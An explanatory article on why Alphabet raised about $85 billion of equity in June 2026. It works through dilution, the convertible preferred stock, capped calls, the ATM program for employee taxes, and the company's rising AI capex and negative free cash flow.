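# Why Alphabet raised $85 billion of equity instead of borrowing more in June 2026

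## What does a company give up when it sells shares rather than bonds?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 1 June 2026 that it would sell new shares to help pay for data centers and the chips inside them. It was the company's first large share sale in two decades. The package grew from $80 billion to $90 billion within days, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Alphabet raised about $50 billion of that in June and may raise up to $40 billion more by gradually selling shares later.

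Alphabet did not look short of money when it sold shares. At the end of March 2026 it had $127 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, against $81 billion of debt, its chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi told investors in Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). The business had generated $174 billion of cash in twelve months. Alphabet then borrowed roughly another $20 billion, and investors had been offering several times the money it sought in its bond sales. A company in that position can normally borrow what it needs and repay on schedule without giving up any ownership, but Alphabet chose to sell part of its ownership instead.

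### Three places to find the money

A company can pay for an investment with cash from its own business, with borrowed money, or with money from new shareholders. Alphabet now uses all three. According to Semafor (2026), cash from advertising, cloud services and e-commerce easily covered the big technology companies' early spending on AI, then the companies started to borrow, and issuing shares is more expensive still.

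A company turns first to cash from its own business because nobody outside has to agree to it. Operating cash flow is what the business brings in after paying its suppliers, staff and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on things that last for years. For Alphabet, these are mainly servers, chips and data centers. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, operating cash flow was $164.7 billion in 2025 and capex was $91.4 billion, so free cash flow was about $73 billion. Two years earlier, free cash flow was about $69 billion. Operating cash flow grew by more than 60% over those two years, but nearly all of the increase went to capex.

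Free cash flow already belongs to the shareholders, and a dollar spent on a server cannot also go to them. In 2025 Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buying its own shares, $10.0 billion on dividends and $14.2 billion on payments related to employee share awards. Together these used nearly all of the year's free cash flow.

A company of Alphabet's size borrows mostly by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Alphabet's 4% notes due in 2054, for example, pay 4% of their face value every year until 2054, when Alphabet repays the face value. Bondholders get nothing more, however well Alphabet does. In return, Alphabet must pay them in full before shareholders have a claim on anything, and they can go to court if it misses a payment. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $48.5 billion of such notes outstanding, with $1.8 billion of interest due within a year and another $35.7 billion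 of interest due after that.

The interest rate a borrower pays depends on what lenders could earn elsewhere and how much they trust the borrower to repay. Lenders usually compare a company's bond with a government bond of similar maturity. If the government pays 4.0% and the company pays 4.6%, the difference of 0.6 percentage points is the company's spread, which comes to $60 million a year on $10 billion of bonds. Spreads are strongly affected by credit ratings, which are agencies' graded opinions of how likely borrowers are to repay. When Alphabet announced that it would spend $5.1 billion on its own shares, Moody's (2015), a large rating agency, said the company's rating would not change, because it had $73 billion in cash, very strong free cash flow and only about $5.2 billion of debt. Alphabet's cash was then fourteen times its debt, but by the end of March 2026 it was a little over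 one and a half times.

Shareholders own what is left after everyone else has been paid, which may be a fortune or nothing. The company never repays them, so a shareholder who wants the money back has to sell the shares to another investor. The company doesn't owe them a dividend either. Alphabet paid 21 cents a share each quarter from the spring of 2025, but its board can decide not to pay at any time, and that would not be a default.

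The company instead gives shareholders a permanent share of its future profits. New shares reduce the portion of the company that each existing share represents, which is called dilution. Alphabet had 12,116 million shares on 22 April 2026 and 12,230 million on 15 July, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) filings for the first and second quarters. Someone who owned 1% of the company in April and neither bought nor sold shares owned 0.99% in July. This is a rough measure because some of the new shares were staff awards, and part of what Alphabet sold in June turns into ordinary shares only later. MoneyWeek's *Should you buy Alphabet shares following $80 billion capital raise?* (2026) put the original $80 billion at less than 2% of Alphabet's market value of $4.4 trillion.

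Existing shareholders don't necessarily lose money when their stake shrinks, because the company also receives the new shareholders' cash. They own a slightly smaller share of a slightly more valuable company. Whether they end up better or worse off than if the company had borrowed depends on what it earns with the money and the price at which it sold the new shares.

### One project, paid for twice

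An invented company, for example, has 30 shares worth $10 each, so the business is worth $300. It has no debt and no spare cash, and it needs $100 for a project. A year from now, the project will be worth $300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The old business will be worth $300 either way. There are no taxes in this example.

The company can borrow the $100 at 5% and owe $105 at the end of the year. Or it can sell 10 new shares at $10 each, which leaves the old owners with 30 of the 40 shares, or 75% of the company.

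| How the company finds the $100 | What the project does | Value of the company | What the lender or new shareholders get | What the old owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows it | Succeeds | $600 | $105 | $495 |
| Borrows it | Fails | $300 | $105 | $195 |
| Sells shares | Succeeds | $600 | $150 | $450 |
| Sells shares | Fails | $300 | $75 | $225 |

If the project succeeds, the old owners end up $45 better off by borrowing than by selling shares, because the lender gets only $105, while new shareholders would have taken a quarter of the winnings. If it fails, borrowing leaves the old owners $30 worse off, because they still owe the lender $105 and bear the whole loss themselves instead of sharing a quarter of it with new shareholders.

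So debt makes the good outcome better for the old owners and the bad outcome worse. If success and failure are equally likely, they keep $345 on average with debt and $337.50 with shares. They give up the $7.50 difference in return for sharing the risk. The lender is certain to earn 5%, while the new shareholders earn 12.5% on average but may lose a quarter of their money, a risk they would hardly accept for 5%. This is why shares are usually called the more expensive way to raise money.

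A share can be expensive to issue even if its dividend is low. In the invented company, the new shareholders receive no dividend, but they get $150 when the project succeeds. Michael Field, chief equity analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told MoneyWeek that public equity was the cheapest source of cash available, particularly with interest rates rising. Field has a point if cost means the cash a company pays out. Alphabet (2026) agreed to sell Class A shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran until 2025, at $351.81 each. At the 2025 dividend, each of those shares costs Alphabet 84 cents a year, about a quarter of one percent of the sale price.

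The price of the new shares can reverse the comparison. If excited investors pay $20 for the same shares, the company has to sell only 5, and the old owners keep 30 out of 35, or about 86%. Their stake is worth $514 if the project succeeds and $257 if it fails, which is better than borrowing in both cases. If gloomy investors pay only $5, the company must sell 20 shares, and the old owners' remaining 60% is worth $360 or $180, which is worse than borrowing in both cases. Managers who think the market has overpriced their company therefore have a reason to sell shares. Investors know this, which is one reason share prices often dip when a company announces a sale.

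The table also leaves out the worst risk of debt, because it assumes that the old business holds its value and that the company can repay the $105 when it is due. If the project fails and the old business collapses too, leaving the whole company worth only $80, the lender takes all $80 and the old owners have nothing. Had the company sold shares instead, the old owners would still hold three quarters of it, worth $60. More importantly, no lender could demand repayment, so the company could wait and perhaps recover. For a small firm with one big project, this protection can matter more than the average return. It was worth less to Alphabet in June 2026, because the company raised only one or two percent of its market value, compared with a third in the example, and its collapse was very unlikely.

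### Alphabet and its own shares

Alphabet still makes most of its money from advertising. Of its $402.8 billion in revenue in 2025, $294.7 billion came from ads, including $224.5 billion from Google Search and related services. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software to other organizations, brought in $58.7 billion, 36% more than the year before. Subscriptions, the app store and devices such as Pixel phones came to $48.0 billion. The remaining businesses, including the driverless-car company Waymo, had revenue of $1.5 billion.

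Alphabet has two classes of publicly traded shares. Class A shares (GOOGL) carry one vote each, while Class C shares (GOOG) carry none. Both give the same claim on profits, so their prices stay close together. Class B shares carry ten votes each and are not publicly traded. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own about 89% of them. Their Class B shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet shares but gave them 52.7% of the votes at the end of 2025.

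Alphabet's founders lose little control when the company sells shares, although control is often a large part of what owners give up in such a sale. Class C shares carry no votes, so selling them doesn't change anyone's voting power. Even if Alphabet sold only Class A shares, it would have to issue roughly 750 million of them, worth some $265 billion at the price Berkshire paid, before the founders' Class B holding fell below half of the votes.

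Before 2026 Alphabet had rarely sold shares. Google's *10-K* for 2006 lists three sales, which together raised about $7.5 billion: the stock market debut in August 2004 ($1.2 billion after costs), a sale in September 2005 ($4.3 billion) and another in April 2006 ($2.1 billion). News reports seem to have missed the 2006 sale. They generally gave 2005 as the date of Alphabet's last sale, and Semafor called the June deal the first straight equity raise since then. The 2005 sale, at $295 a share, was the biggest of its kind by an American technology company since at least 1996, as techpartner.news reported at the time, which may be why people remember it. Google made the 2006 sale partly to supply funds that copy the S&P 500 share index, which had to own its stock after it joined the index on 31 March, according to Simpson Thacher (2006), the law firm that represented the underwriter.

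Alphabet has been buying back its own shares since 2015. In a buyback a company spends cash on its own shares and cancels them, which reverses dilution because each remaining share then represents a larger portion of the business. In October 2015 Alphabet (2015) authorized the purchase of up to $5,099,019,513.59 of Class C stock, which is a billion times the square root of 26, the number of letters in the alphabet. *Alphabet sets share buyback, shares jump almost 9%*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, noted that this was the company's first buyback and that it surprised investors. Purchases started small, with Alphabet (2016) reporting that it spent $1.8 billion in the last three months of 2015.

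Alphabet spent $279 billion buying back its own shares from 2021 to 2025, according to yearly totals that edgar.tools compiled from the company's filings. That is about 37 times what it raised from its three early share sales. In 2024 alone it spent $62.2 billion, more than the latest share sale brought in during June 2026.

Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, Alphabet bought back 1,147 million shares and issued 386 million new ones, essentially all to employees, so about a third of the buybacks only offset shares issued as pay. The total share count fell from 12,849 million to 12,088 million. An investor who owned 1% of the company at the start and kept the same shares owned 1.06% at the end.

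Alphabet made its last share buybacks of 2025 in November and stopped buying in 2026. It paid an average of about $189 a share in 2025. In June 2026, Berkshire paid 86% more than that for Class A shares.

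## What exactly did Alphabet sell in June 2026?

In June Alphabet sold ordinary shares to the public and to Berkshire Hathaway, as well as preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares in 2029. It may also gradually sell up to $40 billion of shares through an at-the-market (ATM) program, on the stock exchange at around the market price of the day. The $85 billion reported in headlines includes the full $40 billion, although the ATM program had raised nothing by the end of June.

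| Billions of dollars | Announced, 1 June | Priced, 2 June | With the banks' options | Received by 30 June, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and C shares sold to the public | 15 | 18 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 15 | 16.75 | 19.25 | 19.1 |
| Class A and C shares sold to Berkshire | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| ATM program | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 84.75 | about 90 | 49.6 |

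### From $80 billion to $90 billion

Alphabet announced the package on Monday 1 June (Alphabet, 2026). It had already agreed to Berkshire's $10 billion investment and signed the ATM agreement, so only the two public sales could still change in size. The next day, Alphabet set the prices and raised the sale of ordinary shares from $15 billion to $18 billion and the sale of preferred stock from $15 billion to $16.75 billion (Alphabet, 2026).

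The last $5.2 billion came through the banks. In an underwritten offering, banks buy new securities from the company and resell them to investors at a small margin. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led a group of more than two dozen banks. Alphabet gave the group options to buy about 15% more of each security on the same terms, which is common in large share sales. Banks typically sell the extra shares to investors from the start. If the price falls, they can go into the market to buy the shares they owe, which also supports the price a little. If the price holds, they use the option to buy the shares from the company. The banks used Alphabet's options in full, which took the total to about $90 billion by 4 June, according to Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet.

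The sales of ordinary shares closed that day, and the sale of preferred stock closed on 5 June. Alphabet received $49.6 billion after the banks' margin of just under 1% and some small expenses. It spent $1.0 billion of that almost at once on options on its own shares (the capped call described below), leaving about $48.6 billion for other uses.

### What the public and Berkshire paid

The public paid $355.20 for each Class A share and $351.80 for each Class C share. Both prices were 1.8% below that day's closing prices of $361.85 and $358.39, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for these shares. A company selling this many shares at once usually has to offer a discount. On the 58.6 million shares in the public sale, the discount was worth about $390 million, nearly twice what the banks earned for selling the shares.

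Berkshire paid less than the public, at $351.81 for Class A and $348.20 for Class C, but Alphabet raised almost the same amount per share from both because the banks did not take their usual margin on the Berkshire sale. The public paid $355.20 for a Class A share, of which Alphabet kept $351.74 after the banks' margin, 7 cents less than it got from Berkshire. On Class C shares it kept $348.38 from the public, 18 cents more than from Berkshire. Berkshire's price was 2.8% below the closing prices on 2 June, but it was already known on 1 June, before anyone knew what other investors would pay.

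Berkshire put about $5 billion into each class and got 28.6 million shares in total, a little over 0.2% of the company. It had been building a stake since the third quarter of 2025. Because the sale was private, Berkshire could not freely resell the shares in the United States at first. Alphabet therefore granted it registration rights, a promise to do the paperwork that a public resale requires. The shares were otherwise the same as those anyone can buy on the exchange, with the same dividend and votes.

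### Preferred stock that has to convert

The preferred stock pays a fixed dividend for three years, much as a bond pays interest. On or about 15 May 2029, Alphabet will normally give holders ordinary shares instead of repaying their money. Until then, they rank behind lenders and ahead of ordinary shareholders.

Alphabet issued 19.25 million preferred shares with a face value of $1,000 each, in two equal series. Series A converts into Class A shares and Series B into Class C shares. Investors bought one-twentieth interests in the preferred shares for $50 each and can trade them on Nasdaq.

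Each preferred share earns 6.25% a year, or $62.50, in quarterly payments. The first payment is smaller because it covers only part of a quarter. Altogether a holder who stays to the end can expect about $184 in dividends. The number of ordinary shares the holder then gets depends on their average price over 20 trading days shortly before the conversion date. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the Series A stock sets out the rule:

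- If the average Class A price is below $355.11, which is almost exactly what the public paid in June 2026, the holder gets 2.8160 shares.
- Between $355.11 and $444.05, the holder gets however many shares are worth $1,000.
- Above $444.05, which is 25% more than the lower threshold, the holder gets 2.2520 shares.

The table applies this to three possible prices. For comparison, the last column shows the result for an investor who spent the same $1,000 on Class A shares at the public price and collected about $7 in total dividends, at the current rate of 22 cents a share each quarter.

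| Class A price in May 2029 | Shares received per preferred share | Value of those shares | Value with preferred dividends | $1,000 of Class A shares instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2.8160 | $844.80 | $1,029 | $852 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000.00 | $1,184 | $1,133 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | $1,126.00 | $1,310 | $1,415 |

Apart from the dividends, the preferred holder loses as much as any other shareholder when the share price falls. At $300 the shares are worth 16% less than the holder paid, and no lender would accept a loan that worked like that. If the share price rises, the holder gains nothing from the first 25% and gets only about four fifths of any gain after that. The dividends compensate for this. Ignoring what either investor could earn by reinvesting dividends, the preferred stock was a better purchase than the ordinary shares if the share price is below about $418, and a worse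 one above that.

If Alphabet's shares do well, it will have raised the $19.25 billion by issuing about 44 million ordinary shares, compared with about 54 million if it had sold ordinary shares in June. In exchange, it pays about $1.2 billion a year in preferred dividends, or roughly $3.5 billion by May 2029. If its shares do badly, it will have paid those dividends and still have to issue about 54 million shares.

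The dividends are less binding than interest on a bond. Alphabet can pay them in new shares instead of cash, valuing those shares at 97% of their recent average price. It can also miss a payment without defaulting. The unpaid amount then accumulates, and until Alphabet has paid it or set the money aside, it generally can't pay dividends on its ordinary shares or buy any of them back. After six missed quarters, the preferred holders gain the right to elect two directors. Alphabet has enough cash that these terms probably won't matter, but they make its obligations on $19.25 billion of the June money stricter than those on ordinary shares and looser than those on a bond.

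Holders can convert early, but few have a reason to, since they would give up the remaining dividends and normally get only the minimum of 2.2520 shares.

### A billion dollars to limit dilution

Alphabet bought capped calls on its own shares from banks. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike, and pays off if the market price ends up higher. With a capped call, the payoff stops growing once the share price reaches a cap. For Class A shares, the strike is $444.05, the preferred stock's upper threshold, and the cap is $532.67, 50% more than the public paid in June. The options cover the minimum number of shares that the preferred stock can convert into.

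Suppose Class A shares are at $500 when the preferred stock converts. Alphabet owes each Series A holder 2.2520 shares, worth $1,126. The option pays Alphabet the difference between $500 and $444.05 on each of those shares, a total of $126, which the banks pay in Alphabet shares. Alphabet therefore issues 2.2520 shares and gets 0.2520 back, for a net of two shares, worth $1,000. The banks cover the other $126 that the holder receives.

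This works only up to the cap. At $600 a share, the holder's shares would be worth about $1,351, but the option would pay only about $200, and Alphabet's other shareholders would bear the rest. The agreements also depend on the banks being able to pay in 2029. Alphabet holds no collateral, so if a bank fails, Alphabet would be one of its unsecured creditors.

Alphabet paid $439.7 million for the options on the original Series A sale and $1.0 billion in total for the options on both series, including those on the extra stock the banks bought. The options will return at most about $3.8 billion worth of shares. They expire worthless if the share price is $444 or less, and Alphabet recovers the $1.0 billion only if the price reaches about $467, not counting three years' interest on the money.

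Alphabet spent $1 billion on options that pay only if its shares rise by more than a quarter, which a company would be unlikely to do if it were sure its shares were overpriced. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Alphabet's managers were simply selling expensive stock, because companies often buy such options, known as capped calls, alongside convertible securities to reassure shareholders about dilution.

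### The ATM program and employees' taxes

The ATM program makes up nearly half of the $85 billion, and its main purpose relates to how Alphabet pays its staff. Much of their pay comes as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. When the units vest, employees receive the shares and owe income tax on their value that day.

Employees often don't have the cash for that tax, so Alphabet holds back some of the shares and pays the tax authorities itself. In the first half of 2026, units covering 86 million shares vested, but Alphabet issued only about 55 million new shares to employees, so it held back a little over a third. For example, an employee with 100 shares vesting at $350 each has $35,000 of taxable income. If the tax is 36%, Alphabet delivers 64 shares, never issues the other 36, and pays the $12,600 tax in cash.

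This has the same effect as a buyback, because Alphabet has spent $12,600 to keep 36 shares out of circulation. The ATM program changes nothing for the employee. Alphabet still delivers 64 shares and pays the $12,600, but it then sells about 36 new shares on the exchange to recover that cash. It ends up with about 100 more shares outstanding and no less cash than before.

Many other companies get the same result by giving employees all 100 shares and having a broker sell 36 to pay the tax, a method known as "sell to cover". Alphabet said its program would mimic this. It described the change as administrative and meant to last "for a period of time".

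Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion from the program for taxes due in calendar 2026. It withheld $10.8 billion in the first half of the year, up from $5.9 billion a year earlier, so a total of $30 billion implies about $19 billion in the second half. Part of the increase comes from the share price, because the tax depends on what the shares are worth at vesting. The units that vested in the first half had been worth an average of $165 each when Alphabet granted them, less than half the price in June. Even so, the $30 billion estimate looks high. Any money left over goes to general corporate purposes.

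Alphabet does not have to sell anything under the program. It chooses how many shares to offer each day and the lowest price it will take. It pays the banks a commission of up to 0.5%, about half the margin on the June sales. It planned to wait until it reported second-quarter results or 60 days had passed, whichever came first, so that the new sales would not compete with the June offering. At the end of June the full $40 billion was still available.

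### Is this money for AI?

Alphabet presented all $80 billion as an equity raise "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute", but about $30 billion of it, most of the ATM program, goes to pay employees' taxes. Only the money raised in June and the rest of the program, at most about $60 billion, could go directly to data centers and chips.

But Alphabet has to pay these taxes whether or not it sells shares. Without the ATM program, it would pay them with cash from its ordinary business. With the program, it can use that cash to buy servers instead. A dollar raised for taxes therefore supports AI spending about as well as a dollar raised for servers, as long as Alphabet spends the freed cash on servers.

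The $50 billion that Alphabet received in June can't be tied strictly to AI. Alphabet promised to use it for "general corporate purposes", which include AI infrastructure, and did not put it in a separate account. In the first half of 2026, the company also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets such as patents, and $22.1 billion on investments that don't trade on a market. One could equally say that the new shareholders paid for those and that advertising revenue paid for the chips.

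For 2026, at least, the share sale mostly changed how Alphabet would pay for spending it had already planned. On its first-quarter earnings call, the company had told investors that it would spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capex in 2026. It gave the same range when it priced the shares on 2 June, even though it had just raised the size of the sale by nearly $5 billion. Alphabet had also said that capex would be significantly higher in 2027, without giving a figure, and the new equity may have made that increase possible.

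The ATM program is equity financing, even though the money is for taxes rather than data centers. Alphabet could instead have borrowed $30 billion to pay the taxes, or paid them from cash and borrowed more for data centers. Either way, it would have ended the year with fewer shares and more debt.

### How much ownership the shareholders gave up

At the end of March, Alphabet had 12,116 million shares of all classes. The June sales to the public and Berkshire added 87.1 million. The preferred stock will add between 43.6 million and 54.5 million in 2029, not counting any shares Alphabet gets back through the capped call. If Alphabet sold the whole ATM program at the public prices of 2 June, it would issue about 113 million more.

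| New shares, added up | Millions | As a share of the March total | What a 1% owner would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold in June | 87.1 | 0.72% | 0.993% |
| With the preferred stock, at the maximum rate | 141.6 | 1.17% | 0.988% |
| With the full ATM program as well | 254.7 | 2.10% | 0.979% |

These figures leave out the shares that Alphabet gives its employees in the normal course. They account for most of the difference between the 87 million shares sold in June and the actual rise of 114 million in the second quarter. (Readers who check the prospectus for the ordinary shares will find a total of 12,284 million shares after the public offering. The three classes listed just above it add up to only 12,166 million, which fits the other filings.)

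The ATM line is the least certain because the number of shares depends on the price at which Alphabet sells them. Raising $40 billion would take 133 million shares at $300 but 80 million at $500. At June prices, if Alphabet sold only the $30 billion it expected to need for taxes, total dilution would be about 1.9% rather than 2.1%.

It is also debatable whether the ATM program is to blame for that dilution. When employees earned 100 shares under the old method, Alphabet issued 64 and paid for the other 36 in cash, which also belonged to the shareholders. Under the new method, it issues the equivalent of all 100 and keeps the cash. The employees' pay costs the same either way, but only the new method reflects the full cost in the share count.

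Even if Alphabet sold the whole package, it would replace only a little over a fifth of the shares it bought back in the three years to the end of 2025.

### Was it the largest share sale ever?

Investors paid Alphabet $50 billion in June, and that is the fair figure to compare with other equity offerings. Press reports called the deal the largest equity offering in history, but the $85 billion and $90 billion totals behind that claim include $40 billion of shares that Alphabet had not yet sold and might never sell.

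Even that is more than the best-known earlier deals. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, took in less than $30 billion in cash when it sold about $70 billion of shares in 2010, because the Brazilian government paid for more than $40 billion of them with rights to undeveloped oil. Saudi Aramco's stock market debut in 2019 raised $29.4 billion, but all of it went to the Saudi state, which was selling shares it already owned. The Japanese telephone company NTT also received nothing when the government sold about $37 billion of its shares in November 1987.

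Excluding government rescues of failing banks and insurers, Alphabet appears to have raised more cash from a share sale than any company before it. The record depends on counting the June deals as one. The public sale of ordinary shares raised $20.7 billion, less than Aramco's debut, and the total reaches $50 billion only with the preferred stock and Berkshire's purchase. The record is also not adjusted for inflation, and the NTT sale would be worth roughly $100 billion in today's money.

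## How large is the spending that the money is meant to pay for?

Alphabet spent about $31 billion on capital expenditure in 2022 and expects to spend around $200 billion in 2026. When it sold shares in June, its business was still generating almost enough cash to cover the year's capital expenditure. Most of the shortfall for 2026 came from acquisitions and employees' taxes, and Alphabet had enough cash on hand to cover those too, so the new money mattered more for 2027.

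### From $31 billion to $200 billion a year

Capex barely rose in 2023, to $32.3 billion, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. In its February *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Alphabet said it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, Investing.com reported in *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears*, so the plan was about 50% above their forecast.

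Alphabet has raised the forecast twice since then, to $180–190 billion in April, on its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and to $195–205 billion in July, when analysts on average expected $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said the July increase was mainly due to faster delivery of capacity, in remarks carried by Webull. Some of the extra $15 billion may therefore be money that Alphabet would otherwise have spent in 2027. Alphabet left the forecast unchanged in October.

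About 60% of the spending goes to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global. A building can house several generations of chips, but its servers need replacing after some years, so Alphabet will have to repeat much of this spending just to keep the capacity it has. The spending is already reducing profits through depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. Depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

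Even so, Alphabet has less computing power than it could use. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February that he expected supply to be tight all year, Fortune (2026) reported. By July Alphabet was renting extra capacity from other companies at a higher cost than its own. That rent is an operating expense, so it reduces operating cash flow and is not included in capex.

Alphabet does not appear to have published a capex figure for 2027. In July, Ashkenazi repeated only that capex would increase "significantly" and promised details later. Analysts estimate around $300 billion. *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes a forecast of more than $300 billion to Alphabet, but since no official figure appears to support this, it is safer to treat it as an estimate too.

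### The gap as it looked on 1 June

The table below uses what Alphabet had told investors by the day it announced the sale. It assumes that operating cash flow for the year would equal the $174 billion of the previous twelve months, that capex would be at the midpoint of the forecast, and that Alphabet would make no more acquisitions or buybacks. The January to March figures are from Alphabet's first-quarter filing.

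| Billions of dollars | Whole of 2026 | January to March, actual | April to December, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 174.0 | 45.8 | 128.2 |
| Capex | 185.0 | 35.7 | 149.3 |
| Employees' taxes on share awards | 30.0 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
| Acquisitions and intangible assets | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Dividends | 10.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Shortfall | 85.1 | 31.5 | 53.6 |

The shortfall for the whole year is about $85 billion, which happens to match the headline size of the share sale. Capex exceeds operating cash flow by only $11 billion. The rest comes from dividends, employees' taxes and Alphabet's purchases in March of Wiz, a cybersecurity firm, for $29.5 billion and Intersect, an energy developer, for $5.9 billion.

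By June Alphabet had already paid for both companies, partly with bonds it sold early in the year. It still needed about $54 billion for the rest of 2026. It had $127 billion of cash and securities at the end of March and had since raised about $20 billion by selling bonds. It could have paid for everything in the table without selling any shares and still had about $93 billion at the end of December.

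That estimate is somewhat generous, because Alphabet also invests in private companies. Between April and June, it spent $21.1 billion on investments that don't trade on a market, compared with $0.9 billion in the previous three months. Subtracting the $21.1 billion would leave about $72 billion. On the other hand, Alphabet owned shares in the rocket company SpaceX worth $94 billion at the end of June, according to its second-quarter filing, although it was not yet free to sell them.

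Alphabet's finances looked much tighter for 2027. If dividends and employees' taxes again take about $41 billion and Alphabet buys no companies, the shortfall depends on how fast the business grows and how large the "significant" increase in capex is.

| Operating cash flow in 2027 | Shortfall with capex of $250 billion | Shortfall with capex of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $174 billion | $117 billion | $167 billion |
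| $200 billion | $91 billion | $141 billion |
| $230 billion | $61 billion | $111 billion |

If operating cash flow in 2027 were $200 billion, 15% more than in the twelve months before the sale, and capex reached $300 billion, Alphabet would use up the $93 billion left over from 2026 and still be almost $50 billion short. It would need more than that, since a company of this size would want to keep some cash at the end of the year. So if the June money was for AI infrastructure, it was mostly for infrastructure that Alphabet would pay for in 2027.

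### Free cash flow turns negative

Free cash flow fell below zero in the same quarter as the share sale, and fell further in the next one.

| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
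| July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Analysts had expected free cash flow of about −$2.7 billion for the third quarter, according to 凤凰网. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Alphabet's share price fell by more than 12% the day after the results. Analysts had forecast capex of about $55.1 billion, more than Alphabet actually spent, so capex did not cause the miss. The two forecasts imply operating cash flow of about $52 billion, roughly $10 billion more than Alphabet reported.

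Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though operating profit rose 30%. The main reason was working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business. For example, if Alphabet pays for chips in August and a customer pays for the finished system in February, Alphabet is without that cash for six months, even if the sale is very profitable. Paying suppliers in advance and waiting for customers to settle their bills also tie up cash.

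In the third quarter, such changes took $17.4 billion out of operating cash flow, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Rijo lists the largest items as $7.8 billion for "other assets", $3.9 billion for bills that customers had not yet paid, $3.7 billion for income taxes and $3.2 billion for inventory. In July, Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion, including interest, for a European antitrust fine that it had deducted from its profits in earlier periods.

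Inventory, the newest of these uses of cash, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. This is probably in large part because Alphabet has begun selling complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips that Alphabet buys to sell to customers count as inventory and reduce operating cash flow, while chips it buys for its own data centers count as capex.

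Without the changes in working capital, free cash flow would have been about $6 billion in the second quarter and $8 billion in the third. Alphabet should get some of the money back because it expects to record most of the revenue from its existing TPU contracts in 2027. The fine was also a one-time payment. But unpaid bills and advance payments usually grow with the business, so Alphabet can't count on getting all $17.4 billion back.

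The capex figures somewhat understate how much Alphabet is buying, because they record equipment when Alphabet pays for it rather than when it arrives. At the end of June, Alphabet owed suppliers and builders $29.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

The fourth quarter will probably be worse, because Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to reach its forecast for 2026. Even if operating cash flow matches the record $52.4 billion of late 2025, free cash flow for the quarter would be between −$11 billion and −$21 billion. That would bring free cash flow for the year to between −$15 billion and −$25 billion, compared with $73 billion in 2025.

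### A year without buybacks

Alphabet had not resumed its buybacks by the end of September 2026. If it also buys nothing in the fourth quarter, it will have spent $45.7 billion less on buybacks than in 2025, nearly as much as it received from the share sale in June. With buybacks at the 2025 level, the expected shortfall for 2026 would have been about $131 billion instead of $85 billion.

Alphabet stopped buying back its shares some six months before the share sale. The board still allowed buybacks, and at the end of June Alphabet could buy another $69.5 billion of shares under a program approved in April 2025. Stopping buybacks was an easier way to find cash than selling shares, because Alphabet didn't have to pay any banks, offer investors a discount or issue new shares. But having cut buybacks to zero in 2026, Alphabet can't save another $45.7 billion this way in 2027, when capex will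 be higher still.

### Will customers pay for it?

Alphabet says it is spending so much because customers want more computing power than it can supply. The best evidence is Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet recorded as revenue. Alphabet leaves out contracts that customers can cancel. The backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025, $462 billion at the end of March and $514 billion at the end of June.

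Alphabet expected to turn just over half of the March backlog into revenue within 24 months. That comes to at least $115 billion a year, about twice Google Cloud's 2025 revenue, before counting any new customers. Growth so far is consistent with that forecast. Google Cloud's revenue rose from $20.0 billion in the first quarter to $24.8 billion in the second and $30.7 billion in the third, more than double the figure a year earlier. Google Cloud is also profitable, with operating income of $8.8 billion in the second quarter.

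The backlog grew partly because Alphabet changed how it counts it. In the first quarter of 2026, the company began including contracts with an original term of one year or less. In its June presentation, Google said that the backlog had nearly doubled in a quarter but did not mention the new definition.

A few very large customers probably account for much of the backlog. It rose by $222 billion in three months, and even 200 new contracts worth $500 million each would add up to less than half of that. Some contracts must therefore be worth many billions, unless the new definition made an enormous difference. Google Cloud's customers include leading AI laboratories, which often depend on investors to pay their bills. If one of them ran out of money, its contract would be worth much less than its face value, even if it could not legally cancel.

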